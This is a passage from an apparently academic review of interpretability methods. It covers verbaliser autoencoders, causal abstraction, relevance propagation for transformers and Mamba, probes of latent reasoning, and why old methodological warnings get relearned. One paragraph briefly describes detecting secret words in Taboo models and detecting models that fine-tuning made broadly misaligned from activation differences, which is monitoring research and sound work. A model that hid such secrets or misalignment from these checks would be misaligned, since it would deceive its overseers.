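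The reward has the same gap as a sparse autoencoder's explained variance, because it measures only how well the activation is restored. Suppose that $V$ described every cheerful text as "a soup recipe" and every sad one as "a train timetable". If $R$ had learned the same code, it could restore the right activation each time from a false description. Starting from ordinary summaries makes such a crude code unlikely, but the reward doesn't penalise it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it, and cites early evidence from Chalnev. His decoder's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

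Some newer evaluations include the controls that Li and colleagues asked for. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses attributes that a text reveals only indirectly, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay speaks. Qwen3-8B had to name the attribute from either the essay or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the essay. This is evidence that the descriptions reveal information the model would not state when asked. But the verbaliser may have become good at guessing a writer's background from the text that an activation encodes, so the result doesn't establish where the information comes from. A classifier trained directly on the essays would be a stronger text-only baseline.

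Another control is to take the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its original on the same text, which should cancel much of what the text contributes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied this to Taboo models and recovered the secret word for most of them. On the harder task of detecting models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, the method beat a baseline without access to activations but not the best existing methods for comparing models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores a list of candidate concepts instead of generating free-form text. As a control, it keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in a different activation to test whether the ranking depends on the activation.

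### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Verbalisers are an extreme case of a tool that can supply the answer itself, but a method that relies on interventions can do so too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction as a common language for this field. The framework defines when a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher specifies an alignment map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change to the activations. Distributed alignment search looks for a linear map of this kind, and it can activate dormant pathways.

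The definition doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be non-linear, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible map can act as a lookup table. It labels each activation with the value the algorithm's variable would have on that input. To change the variable, it selects another activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The interventions then succeed even though the lookup table, not the network, implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also fitted flexible maps to randomly initialised networks, which had learned no algorithm.

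Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this only if networks encode their variables linearly, which the method can't test by itself. Without the restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same choice when they argued over how powerful a probe should be, and intervening on the network has not removed it. Comparison with a random network is useful here too. If an equally flexible map fits the algorithm to a random network just as well, the fit to the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

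## Which warnings hold for every architecture?

The warning that guided backpropagation copies the input image depends partly on the architecture, because it copies the image less well in a fully connected network than in a convolutional one. Warnings about what follows from a result hold for any network. Other warnings describe errors that can occur in any network but vary in size. Still others concern rules derived for particular layers, which can fail when the layers change.

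### Limits on inference

A network of any architecture can hold information it doesn't use, because one can always add a stored number that no later computation uses. Any network can also contain redundant components, so a null result from ablating a component doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it.

In experiments on sentence encoders, BERT and a vision transformer, probes detected information that the models didn't use. Architecture affects how often this happens, and the vision transformer's design guaranteed that some of its information would go unused. A successful probe may be stronger or weaker evidence of use in a new architecture, but it can't prove use in any architecture.

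### Errors that vary in size

Zeroing an activation can put any network into an unnatural state, but the resulting error may be large or small. It seems to have been large for a typical component of GPT-2 and small for Mistral 7B's attention neurons. Both models are transformers, so a researcher can't infer the size of the error from the type of architecture alone.

Small details of a layer matter too. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, replaced the input vectors at certain positions of a vision-language model with zeros. They take the model to have no bias terms where it computes keys and values, so in the first layer a zeroed position has a zero key and a zero value. It passes on no information, but it still takes up attention. A zero key has a score of 0 with every query, so its share of the attention is

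$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ are the scores of the other positions. If there is one other position and its score is 2, the zeroed position takes 12% of the attention and the head's output shrinks by 12%. With bias terms, the zeroed position would instead add the same constant vector for every input. In later layers the position isn't empty anyway, because its own attention heads have copied in information from earlier positions.

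Untrained-network baselines also vary by architecture. The gap between untrained and trained networks was much smaller for an LSTM than for GPT-2, so a baseline from one architecture can't be used for another.

### The conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a saliency method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers. It treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each layer must hand on exactly as much as it receives. If $x_i$ are a layer's inputs and $y_j$ its outputs,

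$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j R(y_j)$$

A linear layer divides the relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. For $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, the output is 3, so $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives 1. The input scores then add up to the output score.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used the fact that multiplying the gradient by the input is a basic form of LRP. This makes it easy to see which layers obey the rule. Suppose that multiplying a function's inputs by any positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$. A theorem of Euler's then gives

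$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k f$$

ReLUs and linear layers without biases have $k = 1$, so the older networks built from them conserve relevance. Layer normalisation loses nearly all of it. Apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, layer normalisation has $k = 0$, because doubling every entry of a vector also doubles its standard deviation.

For example, normalising $(3, 1)$, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, gives $(1, -1)$. Suppose the network outputs the first entry, 1. A small change to either input leaves the normalised vector at $(1, -1)$, so both gradients are zero and the scores add up to 0 instead of 1.

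Attention breaks the rule in the other direction. If a head reads two tokens with values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, and the query is $x' = 1$, the scores $x_i x'$ are 1 and −1. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is $0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762$. Multiplying gradient by input gives 1.091 for the first token, 0.091 for the second and 0.420 for the query, or 1.602 in total. The total exceeds the output because each token affects the output twice, through its value and through the attention weights. Ali and colleagues show that the size of the excess depends on how the scores and values vary together.

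### Repairs for transformers

Ali and colleagues correct the scores for both layers by treating part of the computation as constant when they calculate the gradient. In layer normalisation, they hold the standard deviation fixed. The first output in the example is then $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. In attention, they hold the weights fixed, which gives the two tokens scores of 0.881 and −0.119, which add up to 0.762.

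The query now receives a score of zero, even though changing it from 1 to −1 would swap the attention weights and turn the output into −0.762. The repaired scores explain how the head used its attention weights, but not why it had those weights. Similarly, holding the standard deviation fixed leaves out the change of scale that accounts for some self-repair. Conservation ensures that the scores add up to the right total, but not that they are distributed correctly.

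To test the repairs, the researchers started with a text made entirely of placeholder tokens and restored the real tokens, most relevant first. If the explanation is good, the probability of the right class should rise quickly, giving a larger area under the probability curve. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, this area was 0.847 for plain gradient times input, 0.855 with the attention repair, 0.907 with the normalisation repair and 0.908 with both. Using both was best on all nine datasets, but on IMDB the attention repair alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. These tests also rely on inputs unlike ordinary text, because they contain placeholders.

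Researchers had been using LRP on transformers for some years by then. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied it to attention heads and stated the conservation principle. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) pointed out that the matrix multiplication in attention breaks conservation, and added a normalisation step to restore it. The same step addressed a problem with skip connections, where relevance is conserved but individual scores can become very large. If a skip connection carries 100 and a block adds −99, their sum is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 between them in proportion gives scores of 100 and −99.

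The repair was not new either. Ali and colleagues cite 2019 work by Arras and colleagues that treats LSTM gates the same way. The early study of attention heads also dates from 2019, so the dates don't establish that anyone ignored an available warning. Ali and colleagues knowingly extended the repair in 2022, and concluded that researchers can't assume common explanation methods will keep working on transformers.

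Its two repairs did not cover every layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions had no rule for the activation functions in MLP blocks. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) covers these too. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a gradient with modified rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers. Bias terms remain an exception. In $y = 2x + 1$ with $x = 1$, the output is 3, but 1 of that comes from the bias, not the input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which adopts AttnLRP's rules, leaves out the bias's contribution because it carries no information about the particular input.

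### Mamba needs different rules

Mamba is an architecture that processes sequences without attention. It carries a state $h_t$ from one position to the next:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In earlier state-space models the matrices were fixed, so the state-space layer was linear and conserved relevance. Mamba computes these matrices from the input, so what the layer retains can depend on the input, but the layer no longer conserves relevance.

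*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identified two more components whose relevance does not equal their output. One is the SiLU activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $x$. At $x = 1$ its output is 0.731, but gradient times input gives a relevance of 0.928. The other is a gate that multiplies two quantities, both computed from the input. If they are $2x$ and $3x$, their product is $6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the output is 6, but the relevance is 12, which follows from Euler's formula with $k = 2$.

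MambaLRP holds $\sigma(x)$ and the three matrices constant, and treats half of the gate's output as constant, which brings the relevance in the example back to 6. Holding only one of the two factors constant would also give 6. But if the factors came from different inputs, that rule would give all the relevance to one input, while the half-and-half rule would divide it equally. Both rules conserve relevance, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the half-and-half rule partly because it did better in their experiments.

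They scored each version by removing parts of the input twice, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant, and comparing the damage. Higher scores are better, and a random order scores about zero.

| Rules applied | Film reviews | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
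| Without the state-space rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

On ImageNet, a simple transfer of LRP to Mamba that included Ali and colleagues' normalisation rule scored 2.548. This was better than plain gradient times input, which scored −0.018, but only about half the full method's score. The simple transfer had none of the three new rules, yet it beat the version that lacked only the state-space rule. Restoring conservation in some layers therefore doesn't guarantee a better explanation than leaving those layers unchanged.

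Later papers continue to revise LRP's rules for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" in its full title, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about cases where LRP disagrees with the effect of removing one part of the input at a time. Such a disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, since removal can create unnatural inputs.

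*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a more general method, DynamicLRP, which follows the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients. It therefore doesn't need a separate version for each architecture. Researchers still have to choose a sound rule for each operation, but the same rule for multiplication, for example, could serve both attention and Mamba's gates.

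### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of these steps with hidden vectors, and use the vector from one step as the input to the next. Nobody can read these "latent thoughts" directly.

Researchers have looked for recognisable patterns in the latent thoughts of reasoning models. Coconut is trained by gradually replacing written reasoning steps with latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues saw signs of breadth-first search in it, because early thoughts seemed to hold several possible paths through a graph and later ones favoured paths that reach the target. CODI learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts, and Shen and colleagues decoded intermediate results of arithmetic problems from those thoughts.

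Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether these patterns depend on the mechanisms that supposedly produce them. They trained both models from GPT-2 Small and added controls. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned tokens in place of the vectors fed back. It also showed the search pattern, and its decoded tokens matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Another control kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages. This reversed the pattern, with the probability of the candidate paths starting high and then falling. The search pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the feedback.

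They then removed the latent thoughts when testing the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| No feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut's search pattern appears on the graph task, where removing the thoughts makes almost no difference. On arithmetic, removing them greatly hurts Coconut but improves the model with mixed training stages. Without the thoughts, that model scores 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained only on written chains. It may have fallen back on written reasoning, since some of its training stages include written steps. If so, the ablation puts Coconut in an unfamiliar situation but the mixed-stage model in a familiar one.

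The mixed model's latent thoughts still influence its answers on arithmetic, although it does better without them. When Aswal and colleagues gave it a different problem but copied in all the thoughts from the original one, its output moved strongly back towards the original answer.

On the graph task, copying the thoughts had no effect in any model, but Aswal and colleagues argue that the thoughts still have some influence. They found the directions to which the training loss is most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times. At high settings, this changed the answers of Coconut and the no-feedback control more often than amplifying random directions did. But activations amplified that much are far from any the model normally produces, and they may change the answers through a dormant pathway. The researchers acknowledge that their interventions can push a model off distribution, and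 that their conclusions are limited by testing small models with six latent thoughts.

This case nearly meets the three conditions for a relearned pitfall. The warning about decodable but unused information was well known, the early claims about latent thoughts lacked matched controls, and a later study showed that the patterns don't establish the mechanism. The neglect was only partial, since some work on CODI had already used interventions.

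### Controls that fit the new setting

Two other studies from 2026 included control tasks from the start. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of a vision-language model that produces latent thoughts between processing an image and answering. Training pushed these thoughts to resemble the features of the relevant image region. They then trained linear probes to predict the answer (A, B, C or D) from either the state that produces the model's answer or the latent thought that is fed back into the model. As a control, they assigned each question a random letter as its label. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, was above 25 points at the answer state and below 10 at the latent thought in all five versions.

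This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, in which the same words recur in the test data, so memorising their tags helps the probe. Here each question occurs only once, so memorising random letters for the training questions doesn't help with the test questions. Even the most powerful probe should score about 25%, so the control can't detect memorisation.

The control also doesn't account for how common each answer is. Of the 191 questions, 71 have the answer A, so always guessing A gives 37% accuracy. In four of the five versions, the probe on the latent thought scored lower, at 33 to 36%. The fifth reached 41.9%, which is hard to reconcile with a selectivity below 10 unless the control did unusually well. At the answer state, the weakest probe reached 48.7%, only about 12 points better than always guessing A.

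Their interventions give better evidence that the model mostly bypasses its latent thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with zeros, adding noise or swapping in thoughts from another question changed accuracy by at most about four percentage points, or eight questions. The versions whose thoughts best matched the image features were the least accurate, although five versions are too few to measure this relationship precisely.

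In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the control to their data more carefully. They studied ordinary written chains of thought in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks. They copied each hidden state from a chain into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a probe to predict whether it would be correct from the hidden state alone.

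Copying works more often for states early in the chain, so a probe could predict success just by detecting a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two sets of control labels. In one, they gave all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn by identifying positions. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual states. They also held out whole questions, so no probe was tested on a chain it was trained on.

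Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful state above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores averaged 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. With one random label per position, the control probes scored about 0.6, so probes could detect position. With shuffled labels, they scored 0.552 and 0.532. The real probes beat this second control on every task in both models, though by only 0.042 on Qwen's causal judgement task.

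These controls show that position isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show what information the probe uses. The study also turned the final state of the direct prompt towards a direction built from the same question's successful and unsuccessful states. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46 to 85%, compared with 69% for its written chains. But sorting the states requires knowing the correct answer, so the directions may partly encode the answer. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task brought no improvement.

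### What to check on a new architecture

Limits on what can be inferred from a method's results apply to new architectures without further testing. For example, a probe can read information that the network doesn't use, so any claim that the network uses that information has to be tested with an intervention from the start. How often a successful probe is misleading still has to be measured.

Estimates of an error's size don't carry over from one architecture to another, so a researcher has to repeat the untrained-network baseline and compare several replacement values on the new network. The same intervention may also mean something different there. For instance, removing latent thoughts may lead one model to write out its steps but leave another without a way to solve the problem.

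The first step in applying a rule derived for particular layers is to list the network's operations and find any that the derivation doesn't cover. For LRP, the researcher can then compare the sum of the scores with the model's output on many inputs. Ali and colleagues did this for a transformer trained on images of digits, and found that the sums from gradient times input tended to fall as the output rose. The test takes little computation, and running it one layer at a time locates the fault. An explanation can pass the test and still be wrong, as the query with a score of zero shows.

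When using a control task, a researcher also has to identify what a probe could exploit in the new data, such as a word's identity or a position in a chain, and check whether it recurs in both the training and test sets. If it doesn't, the probe's accuracy on the control task will stay near chance even when the probe relies on that shortcut.

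## Why did researchers have to learn these limits again?

Researchers who left out a control may have forgotten the warning about it, known the warning but thought it irrelevant, or finished their work before it appeared. The table below therefore records whether studies of transformers lacked the control separately from how later researchers treated the warning. The last column shows whether the researchers who later demonstrated the failure ignored the older warning, derived it again or knowingly extended it.

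Two of the cases come from *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), which reports that two established methods failed when applied to BERT. One identifies relations between words from attention weights, and the other predicts the properties of things from the embeddings of their names.

| Failure | Earlier warning | Control missing on transformers? | Later demonstration | Classification |
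|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads information the network doesn't use | de-Wit and colleagues (2016), on brains; Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), on LSTMs | Yes, in Tenney and colleagues' account of BERT | Elazar and colleagues (2020) | Ignored, then extended |
| An unnatural replacement value causes the damage | Hooker and colleagues (2018), on images | Yes, in Conmy and colleagues' comparison of circuits | *Causal scrubbing* (2022); Li and Janson (2024) | Derived again, ignored, then extended |
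| Other components make up for a loss | Studies of brain lesions; Michel and colleagues (2019), on spare heads | Not clearly | Wang and colleagues (2022); McGrath and colleagues (2023) | Extended |
| A saliency map hardly depends on the weights | Adebayo and colleagues (2018) | Not clearly | Zafar and colleagues (2021) | Extended |
| Attention weights don't explain an answer | Jain and Wallace (2019); Serrano and Smith (2019) | Not clearly | Abdelhalim and colleagues (2026) | Extended |
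| A classifier scores well on meaningless labels | Hewitt and Liang (2019), on ELMo | Partly | Abdelhalim and colleagues (2026) | Derived again |
| Random directions look meaningful | Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | Not clearly | Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) | Derived again |
| Features of a random network look meaningful | Adebayo and colleagues (2018) | Partly, since Bricken and colleagues had checked a small model | Heap and colleagues (2025) | Extended |
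| Relevance scores don't add up to the output | Arras and colleagues (2019), on LSTMs | Not clearly | Ali and colleagues (2022) | Extended |
| Patterns in latent thoughts don't explain the answer | Work on probes and unused information | Partly | Aswal and colleagues (2026) | Partly ignored |

Only one pitfall, that probes can detect information the model doesn't use, meets all three conditions for being relearned, though unnatural replacement values come close. In most rows, the researchers who demonstrated the failure knew the older warning and built on it. The studies that preceded theirs more often neglected it.

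A reference list doesn't reliably show what researchers knew. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite Szegedy and colleagues, but not for the result about random directions that their own paper repeats. Abdelhalim and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* as a source for the assumption that attention weights show importance, but that paper rejects the assumption. Classifying these cases only by whether a citation exists would get at least the first one wrong.

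Researchers had not forgotten the limits in several rows. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks when researchers were only beginning to probe BERT, so nobody had had time to forget them. Wang and colleagues cited the evidence for spare attention heads and looked for copies. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside networks, even got its name because researchers took a warning seriously. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which researchers increasingly distrusted. Gradient-based attribution has since returned as one of the field's tools.

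### Separate communities and vocabularies

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace much of the repetition to a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had published analyses of the internals of language models since about 2016 and had their own popular workshop from 2018. Research on circuits began with image models and turned to language in 2021. It attracted people from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning, many of whom worried that language models could become an existential risk. Until mid-2023, these newcomers shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

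Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who read only work from that point on would have missed control tasks, the attention debate and amnesic probing. One widely read guide credited Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper with activation patching, although two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. By 2023, researchers from the older NLP community were complaining in public. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov wrote that one paper on controlling models through their representations had overlooked about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

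The NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities knew little of each other's work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the NLP community as mostly unaware of the mechanistic work at first. It also reports the mechanistic researchers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms offered deeper insight than the older methods had. That may be true, but a more detailed account of a network needs at least as many controls as a less detailed one.

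Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older field, and Wiegreffe co-wrote the 2019 defence of attention. Much of their evidence for the clash is social media posts, and they do not count how many papers left out relevant work. Their history is plausible and its dates can be checked, but it doesn't measure how much the separation contributed to any particular mistake.

Some safety researchers have made the same complaint about their own community. They report that senior people advised newcomers to start projects rather than read widely. One of their examples is contrast-consistent search, the method for finding truth in activations without labels. The paper that introduced it calls its classifier a probe, but they object that it does not engage with the probing literature, in which others had already trained probes without ordinary labels. Another example is causal scrubbing, which is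 close to earlier work by Geiger and colleagues on causal abstraction.

Wider reading would have helped only partly with contrast-consistent search. The literature on probes gave researchers a general reason to ask what the probe had found. But any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the method's training objective, and because this flaw is specific to that objective, Farquhar and colleagues had to prove it themselves.

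Others in the safety community objected to the complaint, some because they thought "reinventing" was too strong a word for work that merely resembles an older field. Such cases are hard to judge. For example, a critic called Finite Factored Sets, a mathematical framework for inferring causes, a reinvention of causal representation learning, in which researchers try to discover the variables of a causal model as well as the links between them. A defender answered that the framework's inventor knew the standard theory of causality and had deliberately extended it. Both could be right, because a person can build on one literature while missing a neighbouring one.

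Separate research communities also develop their own vocabularies. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several factors. In 2016, Arora and colleagues described word embeddings with several meanings as "polysemous" and in "superposition". Research on circuits adopted "polysemantic" neurons and superposition as its standard terms from 2020 onward. A search for one set of terms will miss many papers that use another. However, Olah and colleagues' 2020 article briefly mentions the older work on entanglement, so using a new term doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of the old one.

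Nobody seems to have measured citations between the two interpretability communities, but *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) measured them for a similar pair of fields. Reward models score a language model's outputs during training, and evaluation metrics score them afterwards. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year on each from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in titles and abstracts. This is a crude way to identify a field, but by this count citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. One test of reward models on translation had no ordinary translation metric as a baseline. When Gehrmann added a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, it scored 86 on difficult translations from English into Chinese, where GPT-4o scored 80. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so including the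 metric would have changed only part of the conclusion.

The split between NLP and mechanistic interpretability explains only some of the cases in the table. Tenney, Hewitt and Elazar all worked on language, so the most complete example of a relearned pitfall happened largely within NLP. Causal scrubbing's developers came from the safety community, but the warning they rederived was better known in computer vision and statistics than in NLP, so a researcher who had read every paper on language models might also have missed it.

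### What "interpretability" refers to

The field's name has also come to refer to different methods. Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that "interpretation" and "explanation" most often meant saliency methods before large pretrained models, and now more often mean mechanistic work. They compare this shift to the one in psychology in the 1960s, when researchers turned from describing behaviour to studying mental representations.

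Such a shift could lead researchers to miss earlier warnings. To someone who learned interpretability as the study of circuits, a paper on saliency maps looks like part of a different subject, even when its test (repeating the analysis with random weights) would also apply to circuits. Sparse autoencoders are the clearest example. Heap and colleagues applied the test to them seven years after Adebayo and colleagues published it for saliency maps.

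Davies and Khakzar sketch the history without counting how people used the words. Their survey also weakens the explanation, because it covers mechanistic work and still repeats the old warning that a powerful probe can memorise its task. Their example is a language model trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. That language model is a probe by definition, but nobody would conclude that the encoder can write English. So some warnings did reach the new literature, particularly those about probes, which both communities kept using.

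### How old is the work that researchers cite?

A more general explanation is that researchers have stopped reading older papers. Several groups have measured citation age, the number of years between the publication of a cited paper and the paper that cites it. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) measured it for about 71,500 NLP papers. About 62% of the works cited had appeared within the previous five years. The share that was at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021, undoing more than two decades of gradual increase. Since about 2000, the most heavily cited papers have also tended to cite work from the narrowest range of years. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that citation age fell steadily among industry-funded AI papers between 2018 and 2022.

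Researchers dispute whether this amounts to forgetting. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. In NLP the average age of cited work fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 6.15 in 2022, but it also fell from 9.54 to 5.93 in computer vision and from 10.91 to 7.61 in machine learning. It hardly changed in computer science outside AI. They attribute the fall to how quickly new results in AI make old ones obsolete.

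Growth alone can lower the average, even if nobody's reading habits change. Suppose that a field's yearly output grows steadily at rate $r$, and that authors choose what to cite at random from everything published so far. The average age of a citation is then

$$\int_0^\infty a\, r e^{-ra}\, da = \frac{1}{r}$$

The number of NLP preprints in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about 32-fold in nine years, so $r$ is $\ln 32 / 9$, or 0.385, and the average age would be 2.6 years. The actual average is 6.15 years, more than twice that. The calculation is rough, partly because the number of preprints grew faster than the amount of research as more people began to post them. But the average age can clearly fall while authors still favour older work.

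Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree that growth explains the decline. They sampled papers from 20 fields and found that the share of citations to work more than ten years old had fallen in many of them, by 12.8% from its peak in NLP, 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% on average. To allow for growth, they divided the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers $V$:

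$$\text{adjusted age} = \frac{\text{average age}}{\log(V + 1)}$$

The decline in NLP persisted after the adjustment, at 10.4%. But the adjustment can create a decline by itself. If the average age stays at 10 years while a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers, the adjusted age falls by 25%. The adjusted age therefore can't separate a change in reading habits from the effect of growth.

Even if researchers had lost interest in old papers, that would explain little here, because most of the warnings weren't old. Hooker and colleagues' paper was four years old when *Causal scrubbing* made a similar argument. Hewitt and Liang's was seven when Abdelhalim and colleagues published theirs, and Szegedy and colleagues' was about eight when Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated its result. None of these papers would have counted as old in these citation studies. Recent corrections can also fail to spread.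 Many recent papers cite the original amnesic probing method without mentioning its better replacements.

The measurements also cover citations as a whole, but one missing citation is enough for a warning to be lost. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly measure whether authors overlook relevant work, because someone would have to judge which older papers were good and relevant. They also say their results don't establish causes.

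### A reasonable doubt about old warnings

Researchers may have had a good reason to set some warnings aside, because transformers differ from the networks that prompted them. A failure that depends on small filters or a single layer of attention might not recur in a transformer. Mohebbi and colleagues describe their field as moving from general methods to ones built for the transformer, and they base this partly on evidence that general methods disagree with one another and become unstable on a new kind of data. If the methods need rebuilding for the architecture, it is sensible to ask whether the criticisms need reworking too.

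The doubt was justified for some of the limits in the table. Relevance propagation needed new rules for attention, and the 2019 debate over attention weights was about networks too simple to settle the question for transformers. But the warning that a successful probe doesn't prove the network uses the information the probe finds applies to any architecture.

Doubt about whether an old warning applies to a new network is a reason to run the old control on that network, since only the result can show whether the warning still applies. Such doubt would explain a missing control only if the researchers had considered the warning and judged it irrelevant, and they would usually say so in print. Elazar and colleagues and Zafar and colleagues did better by testing whether the older concerns held.

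### Two methods fail on BERT

Abdelhalim and colleagues openly describe learning old lessons by trial. They studied how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They followed published procedures closely, expecting them to work, and then added checks.

In their attention analysis, they assumed that the vector at each position still represents the input word there. They found that by the middle layers, the vectors were much less similar to the original word embeddings. They also shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They give no figures for either finding, and the second relies on the same visual judgement it calls into question.

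Low similarity is also weak evidence that the word's identity has been lost. Suppose a word enters as $(1, 0)$ and later layers add $(0, 3)$. The cosine similarity between the original vector and the result, $(1, 3)$, is only 0.32, but the first entry is unchanged and still identifies the word. The concern about mixing is sound, but it wasn't new, even for transformers. Saphra and Wiegreffe list three papers from 2020 that account for the surrounding computation when measuring attention, and Abdelhalim and colleagues cite none of them.

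Their other analysis used feature norms, which are lists of properties that people associate with things, such as "has fur" for a dog. They trained models to predict these properties from BERT's input embeddings, which come before any attention layer. As controls, they shuffled the properties among the things or replaced them with random numbers. They also mapped each set of norms to itself to find the highest score the procedure could reach.

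| Norms | Real features | Highest possible | Shuffled features | Highest possible when shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The first two rows show how well the ten most strongly predicted properties match the true ones, and the last gives a rank correlation. By Abdelhalim and colleagues' own figures, shuffled features scored 33 to 41% as high as real ones, although they write that the two reached "nearly the same scores". Shuffling also lowers the highest possible score, which explains part of the gap. But real features also come closer to their limit, reaching 82 to 93% of it, compared with 51 to 77% for shuffled ones.

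The table does show that a model can score 0.10 on the McRae norms without learning anything about which properties belong to which things, so a researcher can't take the whole 0.25 as evidence of meaning. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 0.15, selectivity.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also replaced each thing's category with a random one, so that a dog might no longer be an animal, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They infer that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they left all the other properties intact, and if categories make up a small part of each list, a method that captured meaning would also lose little. In another test, they replaced the properties with differences in word length, which the models predicted well. Word length has nothing to do with a dog's properties, but an embedding may well contain information about it, so the models could have been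 using information that was really there.

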